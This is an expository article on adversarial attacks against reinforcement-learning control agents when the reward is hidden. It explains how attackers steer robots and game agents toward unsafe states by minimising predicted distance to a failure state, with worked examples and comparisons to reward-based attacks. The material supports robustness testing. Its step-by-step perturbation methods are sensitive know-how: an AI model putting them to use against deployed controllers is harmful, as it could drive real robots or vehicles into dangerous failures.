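# Distance to unsafe states as a substitute for reward in adversarial attacks on control agents

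## What is an attacker missing when the reward is hidden?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have applied the method to walking robots, drones and cars. A neural network usually makes the agent's decisions, and a small, carefully chosen change to the network's input can greatly change its output. An adversarial attack on a control agent exploits this well-known weakness to make the agent perform badly. Researchers run such attacks largely to test how much disturbance a controller can withstand before it is deployed.

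An attacker usually measures how badly an agent is doing by the agent's own reward, and looks for disturbances that lower it. If the reward is hidden, the attacker needs another goal. A common substitute is to pick a physical state that the agent should never reach, such as a robot lying on the floor, and choose disturbances that bring the agent as close to it as possible. How good a substitute this is depends on what the reward would have provided.

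### A cart, a pole and 500 steps

*Cart Pole*, a small simulated task in the widely used software library Gymnasium, has all the parts of a control task. A pole is hinged to a cart that moves along a frictionless track. At every time step the agent receives the state, which consists of four numbers for the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. The policy is the rule that chooses the action from the state. A crude policy would be to push towards the side the pole is leaning to. A trained agent uses a neural network instead.

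Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps (the horizon) have passed. The return is the total reward over the episode, which here equals the number of steps survived, so a pole that falls at step 80 gives a return of 80 and a perfect run gives 500.

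Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses this sum to define two quantities, the expected return from a given state and the expected return after taking a given action in that state. A critic is a learned estimate of the second quantity. For the cart, a good critic would output a high number when the pole is upright and nearly still, and a low one when the pole is at 11 degrees and swinging outwards. Critics help during training, but a finished policy can run without one.

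### Where an attacker can interfere

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan et al., 2019) sorts attacks by the part of this loop that the attacker disturbs. An attacker might change observations through the software that processes a camera's images, or change actions by altering the signals on their way to a motor. An attack on the environment changes the physics, for example by altering the road surface or shifting a weight inside a robot that learned to balance before the shift.

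Observation attacks are the most studied. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave them their standard formal description. The true state is $s$, and the agent sees an altered version of it, but the environment's next state still depends on $s$. Suppose the pole leans 1 degree to the right and the attacker, without touching the pole, shifts the reading 2 degrees to the left. The agent sees a pole leaning left and pushes left, so its own action tips the real pole further to the right.

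The problem is trivial if the attacker can make unlimited changes, so every attack has a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed at each step. A common version caps the change to each observed number separately, but the same cap can be a large change in one number and a small change in another. On the cart, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows the pole's angle to shift by almost 3 degrees (the simulator measures angles in radians), about a quarter of the way to failure, but allows the cart's position to shift by only a fiftieth of the distance from the centre of the track to its limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets budgets task by task, from 0.01 to 0.20 for simulated cars and drones and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator.

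Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the budget for an action attack can represent the energy needed to influence an actuator, or how noticeable the tampering would be. They also compared a limit on each step with a single budget that the attacker distributes over several steps. With the same total budget, the attacker who could plan this distribution did significantly more damage.

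Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the policy network's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, though some can query the network by feeding it inputs and observing the actions. Others have only recordings of the agent, or a copy of its environment to practise in. None of this determines whether the attacker knows the reward. A tester may have every parameter of a policy without knowing the reward formula its developers used to train it.

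### The ideal attack

If nothing were hidden, the attacker's problem would be to push the expected return as low as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the alteration at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ describes how the world moves from one state to the next, $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the length of the episode. The reward function appears only in the sum being minimised, so removing it leaves all the constraints intact. The attacker can still work out, for any alteration, which way the agent will push and where the cart and pole will go, but can no longer tell which of two possible futures is worse.

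Zhang and colleagues rewrite the same problem one step at a time, and their version shows that the loss is larger than it looks. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ under the strongest possible attacker. Then

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of false readings that the budget permits. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, applying this equation over and over converges to the right answer. The reward enters twice, once as the immediate payment $R$ and once inside $\tilde V(s')$, which sums up everything that follows. On the cart the immediate payment is 1 whichever way the agent pushes, so all the harm lies in the second term, in steps that the agent will no longer get to take. Without the reward, an attacker lacks a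 forecast of long-run damage, and any substitute has to supply one.

Practical attacks approximate the ideal. One approach is to train a second agent as the attacker and reward it with the negative of whatever reward the victim receives. *CIVA*, a 2026 paper on attacking vision-based agents, describes one such method, PA-AD, in which the attacker's reward at each step is $-r_t$. This requires the reward values but not the reward formula. Another approach is to search for the alteration that leads to the action with the lowest value estimate from the victim's critic. Zhang and colleagues remark that relying on the critic from training can be suboptimal or impractical, and they designed two attacks that do without it. From here on, "reward-aware" describes any attack that uses the reward function, reward samples or a reward critic.

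### Four ways to lack a reward

"The reward is unavailable" can describe very different situations, and they do not call equally for a substitute.

In the mildest case, the attacker does not know the reward formula but can observe the reward values. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) assumes an adversary who knows neither the policy nor its parameters but "can perfectly observe" the reward after every transition. A tester is in this position when given a simulator that hides its code but prints a score at each step. Reward-aware attacks still work here, since the observed rewards are enough to train an attacker or a critic. Using distance to an unsafe state instead may take fewer resources or less time, but it is not necessary.

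A tester who knows only the task has less information. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, argue that this is the normal situation with a deployed agent, because only the policy is deployed and the developer keeps the reward and critic used in training. The training reward may also contain complicated terms, added to help the agent learn, that no outsider would guess. Even for the cart, knowing the task is not enough to determine the reward formula. Gymnasium offers a second version of the reward, which gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode fails. Without discounting, a fall at step 20 and a fall at step 400 both score −1 under that version, but 20 and 400 under the default. An attacker who guesses the wrong version will misjudge how much an early fall affects the score.

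Zheng and colleagues replace the hidden reward with a yes-or-no indicator of success, such as whether the robot ran far enough or reached the target. This gives the attacker little guidance, so they add incentives for it to explore unfamiliar states. Their attacks cut the performance of agents trained with WocaR, a leading defence at the time, by 34 to 54 percent across four tasks, which suggests that a rough idea of the task can replace much of the reward. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to using unsafe states, because it builds the attacker's reward from the ways the victim agents can fail.

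An attacker may also know nothing about the reward. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which sends actions back over a separate channel. Rewards may come from another source, and encryption can hide any of these signals. The attacker can alter the images but cannot access the environment, so it has to learn from whatever signals it can intercept.

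| Signals the attacker can overhear | What the attacker can learn from them |
|---|---|
| States | A predictor of the next image |
| States and rewards | An estimate of how much reward lies ahead |
| States and actions | An imitation of the agent's policy |
| States, actions and rewards | All of these, plus a model of what each action leads to, which helps in choosing when to interfere |

When the rewards do not leak, Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the agent's goal and cannot tell winning from losing. Their attacks still significantly reduced agents' scores on Atari games. An alteration that causes errors in the attacker's own model tends to cause errors in the agent too, which usually lowers its score. These attacks disrupt the agent without steering it towards a particular bad outcome, which would require the attacker to know of one. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*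 (2026) extends the assumption of a hidden reward to training, with an attack that neither observes nor alters the reward.

In the remaining case, the tester knows the reward perfectly but gets little help from it, which can easily happen to developers testing their own agents. Many attacks find their alteration by following a gradient, the slope that shows which small change lowers the objective fastest. The cart's reward is 1 at every angle short of failure, so its slope is zero. Estimating the slope by trial does not help. Xiao and colleagues do this for policies they can only query, nudging each of $n$ inputs up and down. This takes $2n$ queries, which is 8 for the cart and 20,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. With a flat reward, every estimate would be zero. Lee and colleagues instead use what they call a "noisy proxy", which is the agent's own critic or, if that is unavailable,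 the probabilities the agent gives to its actions, on the assumption that a likely action is a good one. An attacker who learns by trial and error can also do without slopes, because the alterations do affect the return over a whole episode, but this takes many episodes.

### The view that rewards are usually visible

Some researchers think an attacker can easily get the reward. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train their attack on records of altered states, actions and rewards. They call this setup "common and easily satisfied in the real world", arguing that an attacker can typically see all three. This claim is about white-box attacks. Their black-box attacker cannot look inside the target policy but can still interact with the undisturbed environment, and trains a stand-in agent there.

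The claim by He and colleagues is fair for the systems they test, which are Atari games, simulated physics tasks and a football simulator that all compute a reward at every step. It is much less convincing for a warehouse robot, which may not compute a reward at all. Zheng and colleagues say that access to the training reward weakens the black-box assumption, and Fan and colleagues say that the access most safety-directed attacks require is rarely available once a controller is deployed as a black box. But Fan and colleagues' own method gives the claim some support. It takes only recordings of safe behaviour from the victim, but it also collects task rewards from a matching environment to train a substitute policy. In this literature, a "hidden" reward is often hidden only inside the victim, and the attacker can still get a usable reward from a simulator.

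### Unsafe states, safety costs and distance

An unsafe state is a state, named before the attack begins, that the agent should never reach; some papers call it a failure state. For the cart, a pole at 12 degrees would do. A target state is whatever state the attacker steers towards, and it need not be dangerous: it could be the cart standing quietly at the left of the track. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, who attack teams of cooperating agents, choose alterations within the budget so as to minimise

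$$d(\hat s_{t+1},\, s_{\text{fail}}),$$

the distance between the predicted next state and a failure state. The prediction comes from a dynamics model, a function that takes the present state and action and outputs the next state. This distance, minimised in place of the return, is the distance proxy.

The distance expression contains no $R$, and in the cart-pole task it changes with every small movement of the pole, so it has a slope even where the reward is flat. It suits a tester who knows the task but not the reward formula, because that tester can usually name an unsafe state. It is less useful to an attacker who knows nothing about the task, because naming an unsafe state requires some knowledge of what the agent is for. Pham and colleagues define their failure state as one that corresponds to low reward, so they assume the link between closeness and return when they define the target.

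Fan and colleagues study agents that receive two separate numbers at each step, a task reward $r$ and a safety cost $c\ge 0$ that records violations. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs below a limit, and a separate critic can estimate each sum. The attacker tries to raise the total cost, regardless of the effect on reward.

Reward and safety are hard to tell apart in the basic cart task, because a fall ends the episode and stops the reward. They separate if each step the cart spends more than 1 unit from the centre counts as one safety violation. An agent could then balance the pole out there for 500 steps, collecting the full return while committing a violation at nearly every step. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, which introduced a two-step attack with a learned dynamics model, lists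 degraded performance and arrival in unsafe states as two outcomes. Earlier studies cited by Fan and colleagues found that observation attacks can cause safety violations without reducing task reward. In what researchers call tempting problems, some unsafe policy earns a higher return than the best safe one.

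## How does an attack steer an agent towards an unsafe state?

An observation attack can move the agent only through the agent's own actions. To bring the cart's pole nearer to 12 degrees, the attacker has to find a push that would tip the pole further, then find a false reading, within the budget, that makes the policy choose that push. The first step requires a way to predict what an action will do, and the second requires some access to the policy or to a good imitation of it.

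### Luring a game-playing agent

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) introduced the "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and described it as the first attack to plan ahead in this way. They attacked agents that play Atari games from screen images. The attacker picks a screen image as the target state and tries to bring the game to it after $H$ steps.

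The attacker first plans as if it could choose the agent's actions. It uses a video prediction model, a neural network that predicts a future screen from the current one and a list of actions. The attacker draws 2,000 random action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and draws new sequences that resemble those 400. After several rounds, it takes the best sequence as its plan.

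But the agent still chooses its own actions, so the attacker has to make it take the first action in the plan. Lin and colleagues do this by altering the screen the agent sees, using a technique for making an image classifier mislabel a picture and treating the planned action as the wrong label to produce. They stop once no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.007 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two grey levels out of 256. After the agent acts, the attacker makes a new plan from the new screen instead of continuing with the old one, in case the agent did not take the planned action.

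The attack does not use the game's score. To choose targets without bias, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played $H$ random actions and recorded the screen they reached. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. For targets up to 40 steps ahead, the agent ended close enough to the target to count as a success in more than 70 percent of trials in three of the five games. The attack did worse in *Seaquest* and *ChopperCommand*, where several enemies move at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

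The experiments by Lin and colleagues are good evidence that small changes to an image can steer an agent, but they don't show that the steering causes harm. Lin and colleagues motivate the attack with a self-driving car lured into an obstacle, but their target states were screens reached by random play, which need not be dangerous. They measured how often the agent reached the target, not the effect on its score. The same paper has a separate attack for lowering the score, which has no target state and picks the moments when the agent most strongly prefers one action over another.

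### From joysticks to joints

An Atari agent chooses from a short list of actions, so altering its observation either changes its choice or has no effect. A walking robot's policy outputs a force for each joint, which can be any number within a range, and a slight change in a sensor reading usually changes the force slightly. The attacker can therefore use gradients to calculate how changing the reading affects the action and then the next state, without first choosing a particular wrong action.

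In 2020, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues extended prediction-based attacks to continuous-control agents in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*. Their attack learns a dynamics model, then uses it to search for perturbations that bring the agent closer to a chosen failure state. In tests on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid), they found it much more effective and efficient than attacks that use no model, both at degrading performance and at driving agents into unsafe states.

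Weng also worked on the attack on teams of agents whose distance expression appeared above. *Evaluating Robustness of Cooperative MARL* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which Pham and colleagues published at a data-mining conference in 2023 as *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*. (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the "c" for cooperative.) In their main task, *Ant (4x2)*, four agents with two actions each jointly control a four-legged robot and share one reward.

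### The problem the attacker solves at each step

With $\delta$ for the alteration, as before, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ d(\hat s_{t+1},\,s_{\text{fail}})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad a_t^i=\pi^i(s_t^i+\delta^i),\qquad \|\delta^i\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } i\in V_t,$$

$$\delta^i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin V_t,\qquad \ell\le s_t+\delta\le u .$$

The superscript $i$ numbers the agents. Agent $i$ sees $s_t^i+\delta^i$ instead of its true part of the state, $s_t^i$, and its policy $\pi^i$ turns that false reading into an action $a_t^i$. The agents' actions together form $a_t$, and their states together form $s_t$. The dynamics model $f$ predicts the next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$, and $d$ is again the distance between that prediction and the unsafe state $s_{\text{fail}}$.

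The remaining symbols define the attacker's limits. $V_t$ is the set of agents it can disturb at step $t$, and all other agents receive true readings. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of an alteration, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the budget caps the change to each observed number separately, while with $p=1$ it caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker has to decide how to divide it among the numbers. The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ keep the false reading within the range of values that a state can take.

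The dynamics model receives the true state, because altering what the agent sees does not directly change the position of the robot's legs. The alteration affects the model's prediction only by changing the agent's action.

Neither the distance nor the constraints contain a reward, and training the dynamics model does not require one. Pham and colleagues fit the model to recorded triples of state, action and next state by minimizing the squared prediction error. Forecasting long-run damage is usually about half of the attacker's difficulty. Here, that difficulty moves into the choice of $s_{\text{fail}}$, which they specify by hand for each task from what they know about it.

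To solve the problem they use projected gradient descent, a standard way of minimising a quantity within limits. The attacker starts from a random alteration that uses the full budget, predicts the next state, measures its distance to $s_{\text{fail}}$, and works out the slope of that distance with respect to each altered number. By the chain rule, the slope is a product of three parts:

$$\nabla_\delta d=\Big(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat s}\,d .$$

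From right to left, these describe which way the next state should move, which changes in the actions would move it that way, and which changes in the readings would produce those actions. The attacker then takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the slope and projects the result back to the nearest alteration that the limits allow:

$$\delta\leftarrow \operatorname{proj}\big[\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta d\big].$$

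Pham and colleagues repeat this 30 times before the agents receive the altered readings and act. The simulator then produces the real next state, and the search starts again from that state.

Only the slope of the policy requires access to the victim. Pham and colleagues point out that an attacker without the policy's parameters could estimate the slope from queries, but in their experiments the attacker has the parameters.

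### The attack on a line

A one-dimensional system illustrates the whole procedure. The state is a position $x$, and an action $a$ moves it to $x+a$. The policy sets $a$ to $-0.5$ times the observed $x$, so the agent halves its distance to zero at every step. The unsafe state is 5, and the attack's budget is $\varepsilon=0.4$.

From $x=1$, an undisturbed agent chooses $a=-0.5$ and moves to 0.5. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the reading, the agent moves to $1-0.5(1+\delta)=0.5-0.5\delta$ instead. The squared distance to the unsafe state is then

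$$(5-0.5+0.5\delta)^2=(4.5+0.5\delta)^2,$$

and its slope is $4.5+0.5\delta$. For simplicity, start the search at $\delta=0$, where the slope is 4.5. The slope is positive, so the attacker should lower the reading. With a step size of 0.05, the first update gives $\delta=-0.225$. The second would give about $-0.444$, which is over budget, so the projection returns it to $-0.4$, and there it stays. The agent now reads 0.6 instead of 1, corrects too little, and moves to 0.7.

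| Step | Position without attack | Position under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.4 |

Under attack, each new position is half the old one plus 0.2, so the agent settles at 0.4, the only position this rule leaves unchanged. Each step of the attack leaves the agent closer to 5 than it would otherwise have been, but the agent never gets near 5. In this system the final position always equals the budget, so the attacker would need $\varepsilon=5$ to drive the agent to the unsafe state.

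Small budgets can do much more when the system is unstable, like a pole that falls faster the further it leans, because the attacker only has to push the agent past the point from which it can recover. Suppose that the next state is $1.2x+a$, so the position drifts outwards by itself, and that the agent's motor cannot push harder than 0.1. The policy is $-0.7$ times the observed $x$, cut off at the motor's limit. Beyond $x=0.5$, the drift is stronger than the motor. Without an attack, an agent that starts at 0.3 returns to zero. With the same budget of 0.4, the attacker moves it to 0.43, 0.495 and then 0.5275. After those three steps, the agent would drift to 5 even if its readings were correct from then on.

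### Comparison with other attacks

Pham and colleagues compared their attack with three baselines, disturbing one agent in the team at a time. Two baselines add random noise to the observations, one uniform and the other Gaussian. The third adapts a 2020 attack by Jieyu Lin and others, a different group from the one behind the luring attack. It trains a hostile policy for one agent over a million steps to minimise the team reward, then alters that agent's observations so that its actions resemble the hostile ones. Because this baseline uses the reward, it is the most informative comparison for a method that does not.

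In the Ant task at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the distance attack reduced team reward on average 1.42 times as much as the reward-aware baseline did, 4.4 times as much as Gaussian noise and 6.73 times as much as uniform noise.

Such large ratios partly reflect how little noise does at a small budget. For an example at $\varepsilon=0.1$, Pham and colleagues give the total rewards themselves, from which the reductions follow:

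| Attack on one Ant agent, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Total reward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,646 | |
| Uniform noise | 1,664 | 982 |
| Gaussian noise | 1,548 | 1,097 |
| Reward-aware baseline | 903 | 1,743 |
| Distance to unsafe state | 367 | 2,279 |

Here the distance attack reduced reward by 31 percent more than the reward-aware baseline did and 132 percent more than uniform noise did. The distance attack made the robot flip over, which ends the episode early. Under the reward-aware baseline, the robot lasted the full 1,000 steps but earned little reward.

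The distance attack also won in five of six settings where the attacker could disturb two agents at once. In the two-legged *Walker2d* task, however, the reward-aware baseline did better at budgets of 0.2 and below, contrary to the abstract's claim that the distance attack wins in every environment tested.

In *HalfCheetah (6x1)*, a simulated runner controlled by six agents, the reward-aware baseline did less damage than random noise. With the sum of the changes limited to 1.0, the distance attack's reduction in reward was 156 percent greater than the baseline's, but only 37 percent greater than that of Gaussian noise and 42 percent greater than that of uniform noise. Knowing the reward cannot make an ideal attacker worse off, since it could always ignore the reward, so the baseline must be using it poorly. The comparison therefore shows that minimising distance is a practical way to cause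 large losses, but not that distance is a better objective than the reward.

### How accurate does the dynamics model have to be?

Pham and colleagues argue that a dynamics model is easier to obtain than a hostile policy, because training the policy takes many samples and requires control over the agents to collect bad episodes. Their main comparison does not show that the model needs fewer samples, since they trained it on a million transitions and the hostile policy for a million steps. However, an attacker can reuse the model with a different unsafe state, whereas a hostile policy would need retraining for a new objective.

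Their test of cruder models gives better support. They trained three dynamics models for the Ant task and measured each model's mean squared error on 100,000 held-out transitions.

| Training of the dynamics model | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.241 |
| 200,000 transitions, one pass | 0.79 |
| 1 million transitions, one pass | 0.69 |
| 1 million transitions, 100 passes | 0.33 |

Attacks using the three trained models lowered the reward by similar amounts. The least accurate model was trained on a fifth as much data as the other two, and its error was only about a third lower than the untrained network's.

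The system on a line suggests why this could happen. Suppose the attacker wrongly believes that the next state is $x+3a$, or $x+0.1a+0.2$. Both models predict the next state badly, but both correctly have a larger $a$ moving the agent towards 5, so both lead to the same alteration of $-0.4$. An attacker who believed that the next state was $x-a$ would choose $+0.4$ and push the agent away from the unsafe state, to 0.3. The attack needs a model that gets the direction of an action's effect right. In a robot with many joints, this is harder than getting a single sign right, but the model may still not need to predict the size of the effect accurately.

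The training data probably helped too. Pham and colleagues recorded transitions from both the trained policy and a random policy, to avoid overfitting the model to the trained policy's behaviour. An attacked agent leaves its usual path, so a model trained only on normal walking would have to extrapolate to the situations that the attack creates.

Poor prediction did hurt the attack in the Atari results, where Lin and colleagues had to compare whole sequences of up to 120 actions by their predicted endings, and errors can build up along a sequence. Pham and colleagues predict one step and then start again from the true state, which may explain the different finding. Their test covers only one agent in one task, with a model trained in the same simulator as the attack, so it does not establish that a crude model would suffice when the simulator differs from the real robot.

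### What later work changed

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises gradient attacks borrowed from image classification for treating each moment separately, which makes them poor at reducing reward over long periods, and for altering every observed number when only a few, such as certain joint angles, may matter. The first criticism applies less to a distance attack than to one that merely provokes a wrong action, because a fixed $s_{\text{fail}}$ directs successive steps towards the same state. But a distance attack looks only one step ahead, so it cannot plan a detour, such as swinging a pole one way to gain the momentum to topple it the other way. The luring attack can plan a detour if its predictions stay accurate for long enough.

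Fan and colleagues keep the search at each step, but they use an imitation of the victim's policy and a dynamics model learned from recordings, and they replace Pham and colleagues' distance with a learned safety score. The attacker never tries a candidate action in the real environment and doesn't need to query the victim to train the dynamics model. Using an imitation also removes the strongest assumption in the 2022 experiments, that the attacker has the policy's parameters.

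The agents under attack have also changed. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, points out that most earlier attack research studied policies without a world model and did not explain which part of a world model fails under attack. *WMAttack* (2026) describes a newer kind of victim, which compresses its past observations and actions into an internal state, has its own dynamics model, and chooses actions from that state. In the problem that Pham and colleagues solve, a false reading affects only one action, but in an agent with memory it can persist in the internal state and distort later actions too, which a one-step objective does not account for.

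If an agent has its own world model, an attacker can use a target state in another way. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes altering an image so that the agent's internal representation of it matches that of a chosen target. The agent then predicts the future as if it were already in the target state, although its actual state has not changed. In the cart example, the agent would make predictions as if the pole had fallen, whereas a distance attack tries to make the pole fall.

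Some attacks need neither a target nor a forecast. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks world-action models, which are robot controllers that predict the future as well as choose actions. Its simplest attack searches for the image alteration that changes the robot's actions the most, regardless of what the new actions are. This cut one controller's task success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 percent. The attack may be enough for testers who only want to know whether a controller can fail, and they can use it without deciding which states are unsafe.

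*SteerTrace* (2026) tested whether an attack can steer a robot towards a chosen target action, using a single alteration shared across all tasks. The attack caused failures and moved the robot's actions towards the target. The baselines had little effect on how close the actions came to the target, even where they made the robot fail more often. A high failure rate under a general attack is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could bring a robot to a specific unsafe state.

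Observation attacks that recompute their alterations at each step need real-time access to the agent throughout the episode. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) objects to this requirement and instead studies fixed changes to the environment, limited to arrangements that could occur there without an attacker. The objection applies especially to the method of Pham and colleagues, which has to read the true state and complete 30 rounds of search before the agents act. A tester, however, can pause the simulator while the search runs.

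## Why would moving closer to an unsafe state lower the total reward?

The distance attack on the Ant robot cut its total reward from 2,646 to 367 without using the reward, so the loss must come from a link between distance and reward in the task. Two such links are common. The reward may shrink gradually as the agent approaches the unsafe state, or reaching the unsafe state may end the episode, so the agent collects nothing more. A task can have either link without the other, and which one it has greatly affects what a weak attack can achieve.

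### Reward that fades near the unsafe state

Write $u$ for the unsafe state and $d(s,u)$ for the distance from $s$ to $u$. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant $L$. Then $|r(s)-r(u)|\le L\,d(s,u)$, and in particular

$$r(s)\le r(u)+L\,d(s,u).$$

Adding this up over an episode of $T$ steps gives

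$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t)\ \le\ T\,r(u)+L\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(s_t,u).$$

The left side is the undiscounted return, and the last sum is the total distance. An attacker can lower the upper bound on the return by reducing the total distance, without knowing $r$ or even $L$.

The agent on a line from the previous section rests at 0 when undisturbed and at 0.4 under attack, and the unsafe state is at 5. If its reward is $1-|x|/5$, then $r(u)=0$ and $L=0.2$. At 0.4 the agent is 4.6 from the unsafe state, so its reward can be at most $0.2\times 4.6=0.92$, which is exactly what it earns. The attack therefore lowers its reward by 0.08 per step, or about 40 over 500 steps, even though the agent stays far from the unsafe state.

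The bound is not always this informative. If the reward cannot exceed $r_{\max}$, the bound adds nothing until the agent is within $(r_{\max}-r(u))/L$ of the unsafe state. In the example that radius is 5, but for a steeper reward with $L=2$ it would be 0.5, and an agent at 0.4 would be far outside it. The bound is also useless if $r(u)$ is high.

The bound also works in only one direction. If $r(u)$ is low, states close to $u$ must have a low reward, but states far from $u$ can have a low reward too. Suppose the agent starts at $-1$ instead of 1. Without an attack, it moves to $-0.5$ and earns 0.9. The attacker, still steering towards 5, moves it to $-0.3$, where it earns 0.94. The attack has brought the agent closer to the unsafe state and raised its reward. This doesn't violate the bound, which only caps the reward at 1.06 there. The reward rises because it peaks at zero and falls on both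 sides, which a single unsafe state at 5 does not reflect.

### Reward lost when the episode ends

Suppose the same agent instead gets a reward of 1 whenever $|x|$ is below 5, and the episode ends if $|x|$ reaches 5. The attack that moves its resting place from 0 to 0.4 then leaves its return unchanged, even though the agent is closer to the unsafe state at every step.

The cart-pole task works this way too. A pole that falls at step 200 of 500 earns 200 and forfeits the other 300, while a pole that wobbles at 11 degrees for the whole episode earns the full 500. In general, an agent that fails after $\tau$ steps forfeits

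$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where the $r_t$ are the rewards it would otherwise have collected. These have to be positive on balance for the failure to hurt, since in a task that charges the agent for every step, ending early raises the return. Discounting also shrinks the loss. With $\gamma=0.99$, a full cart-pole run is worth 99.3 and a run that ends at step 200 is worth 86.6, so the fall costs 13 percent of the return instead of 60.

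Under a flat reward, getting closer helps the attacker only if it eventually leads to failure. In the unstable system from the previous section, where the motor can't overcome the outward drift beyond 0.5, a small move can be enough. Three attacked steps moved the agent to 0.5275. If the attacker then stops, the agent's distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth at every step, and the agent passes 5 on step 31 of the run, earning 31 instead of 500.

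The total reward depended on whether the agent crossed 0.5. An agent at 0.49 recovers and earns 500 from there, while an agent at 0.51 fails after 34 steps, even though their distances to the unsafe state are 4.51 and 4.49. An attacker who minimises distance will push the agent past 0.5 if the budget allows, but cannot tell from the distance alone that this threshold exists.

The same difficulty appears in the theory of value functions, which give the return an agent can expect from each state. It would be convenient to apply the distance bound directly to this long-run quantity, because then one close approach would limit everything that follows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which that works. Let $L_r^s$ and $L_r^a$ limit how fast the reward changes with the state and the action, let $L_P^s$ and $L_P^a$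 do the same for the next state, and let $L_\pi$ limit how fast the policy's action changes with the state. Two agents that start one unit apart are then at most $K=L_P^s+L_\pi L_P^a$ units apart after one step. If $\gamma K<1$, the proof's recursion settles at a finite limit on how fast the value changes with distance:

$$L_V=\frac{L_r^s+L_\pi L_r^a}{1-\gamma K}.$$

These conditions are sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. For the stable agent on a line, $K=1+0.5\times1=1.5$, so the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is below two thirds. The formula adds the sizes of the agent's displacement and its correction, but the correction opposes the displacement, so the gap between two such agents halves at every step. With the fading reward and no discounting, the return therefore changes by at most $0.2\,(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=0.4$ units per unit of distance.

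The condition fails for the unstable agent because nearby states such as 0.49 and 0.51 have divergent futures. *DeepMDP* (2019), which relies on a similar assumption, calls it "relatively strong" because it rules out such pairs. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) handles systems that spread states apart by letting the gap grow geometrically and capping it at the largest possible distance. This still gives a continuous bound when the reward is smooth. But no such bound can hold with a flat reward that stops at failure, because the undiscounted return is a whole number of steps and changes by at least 1 whenever it changes. These changes also get closer together near 0.5. The return rises from 34 for an agent at 0.51 to 59 for one at 0.5001, and reaches 500 only a minute distance above 0.5.

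Some attackers have instead used reward to predict termination. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scores predicted states by how dangerous they are for the agent. An attacker with access to the reward function can treat a low reward as a sign that the episode is likely to end. For a self-driving agent, the paper uses the car's distance from the centre of the road rather than the reward.

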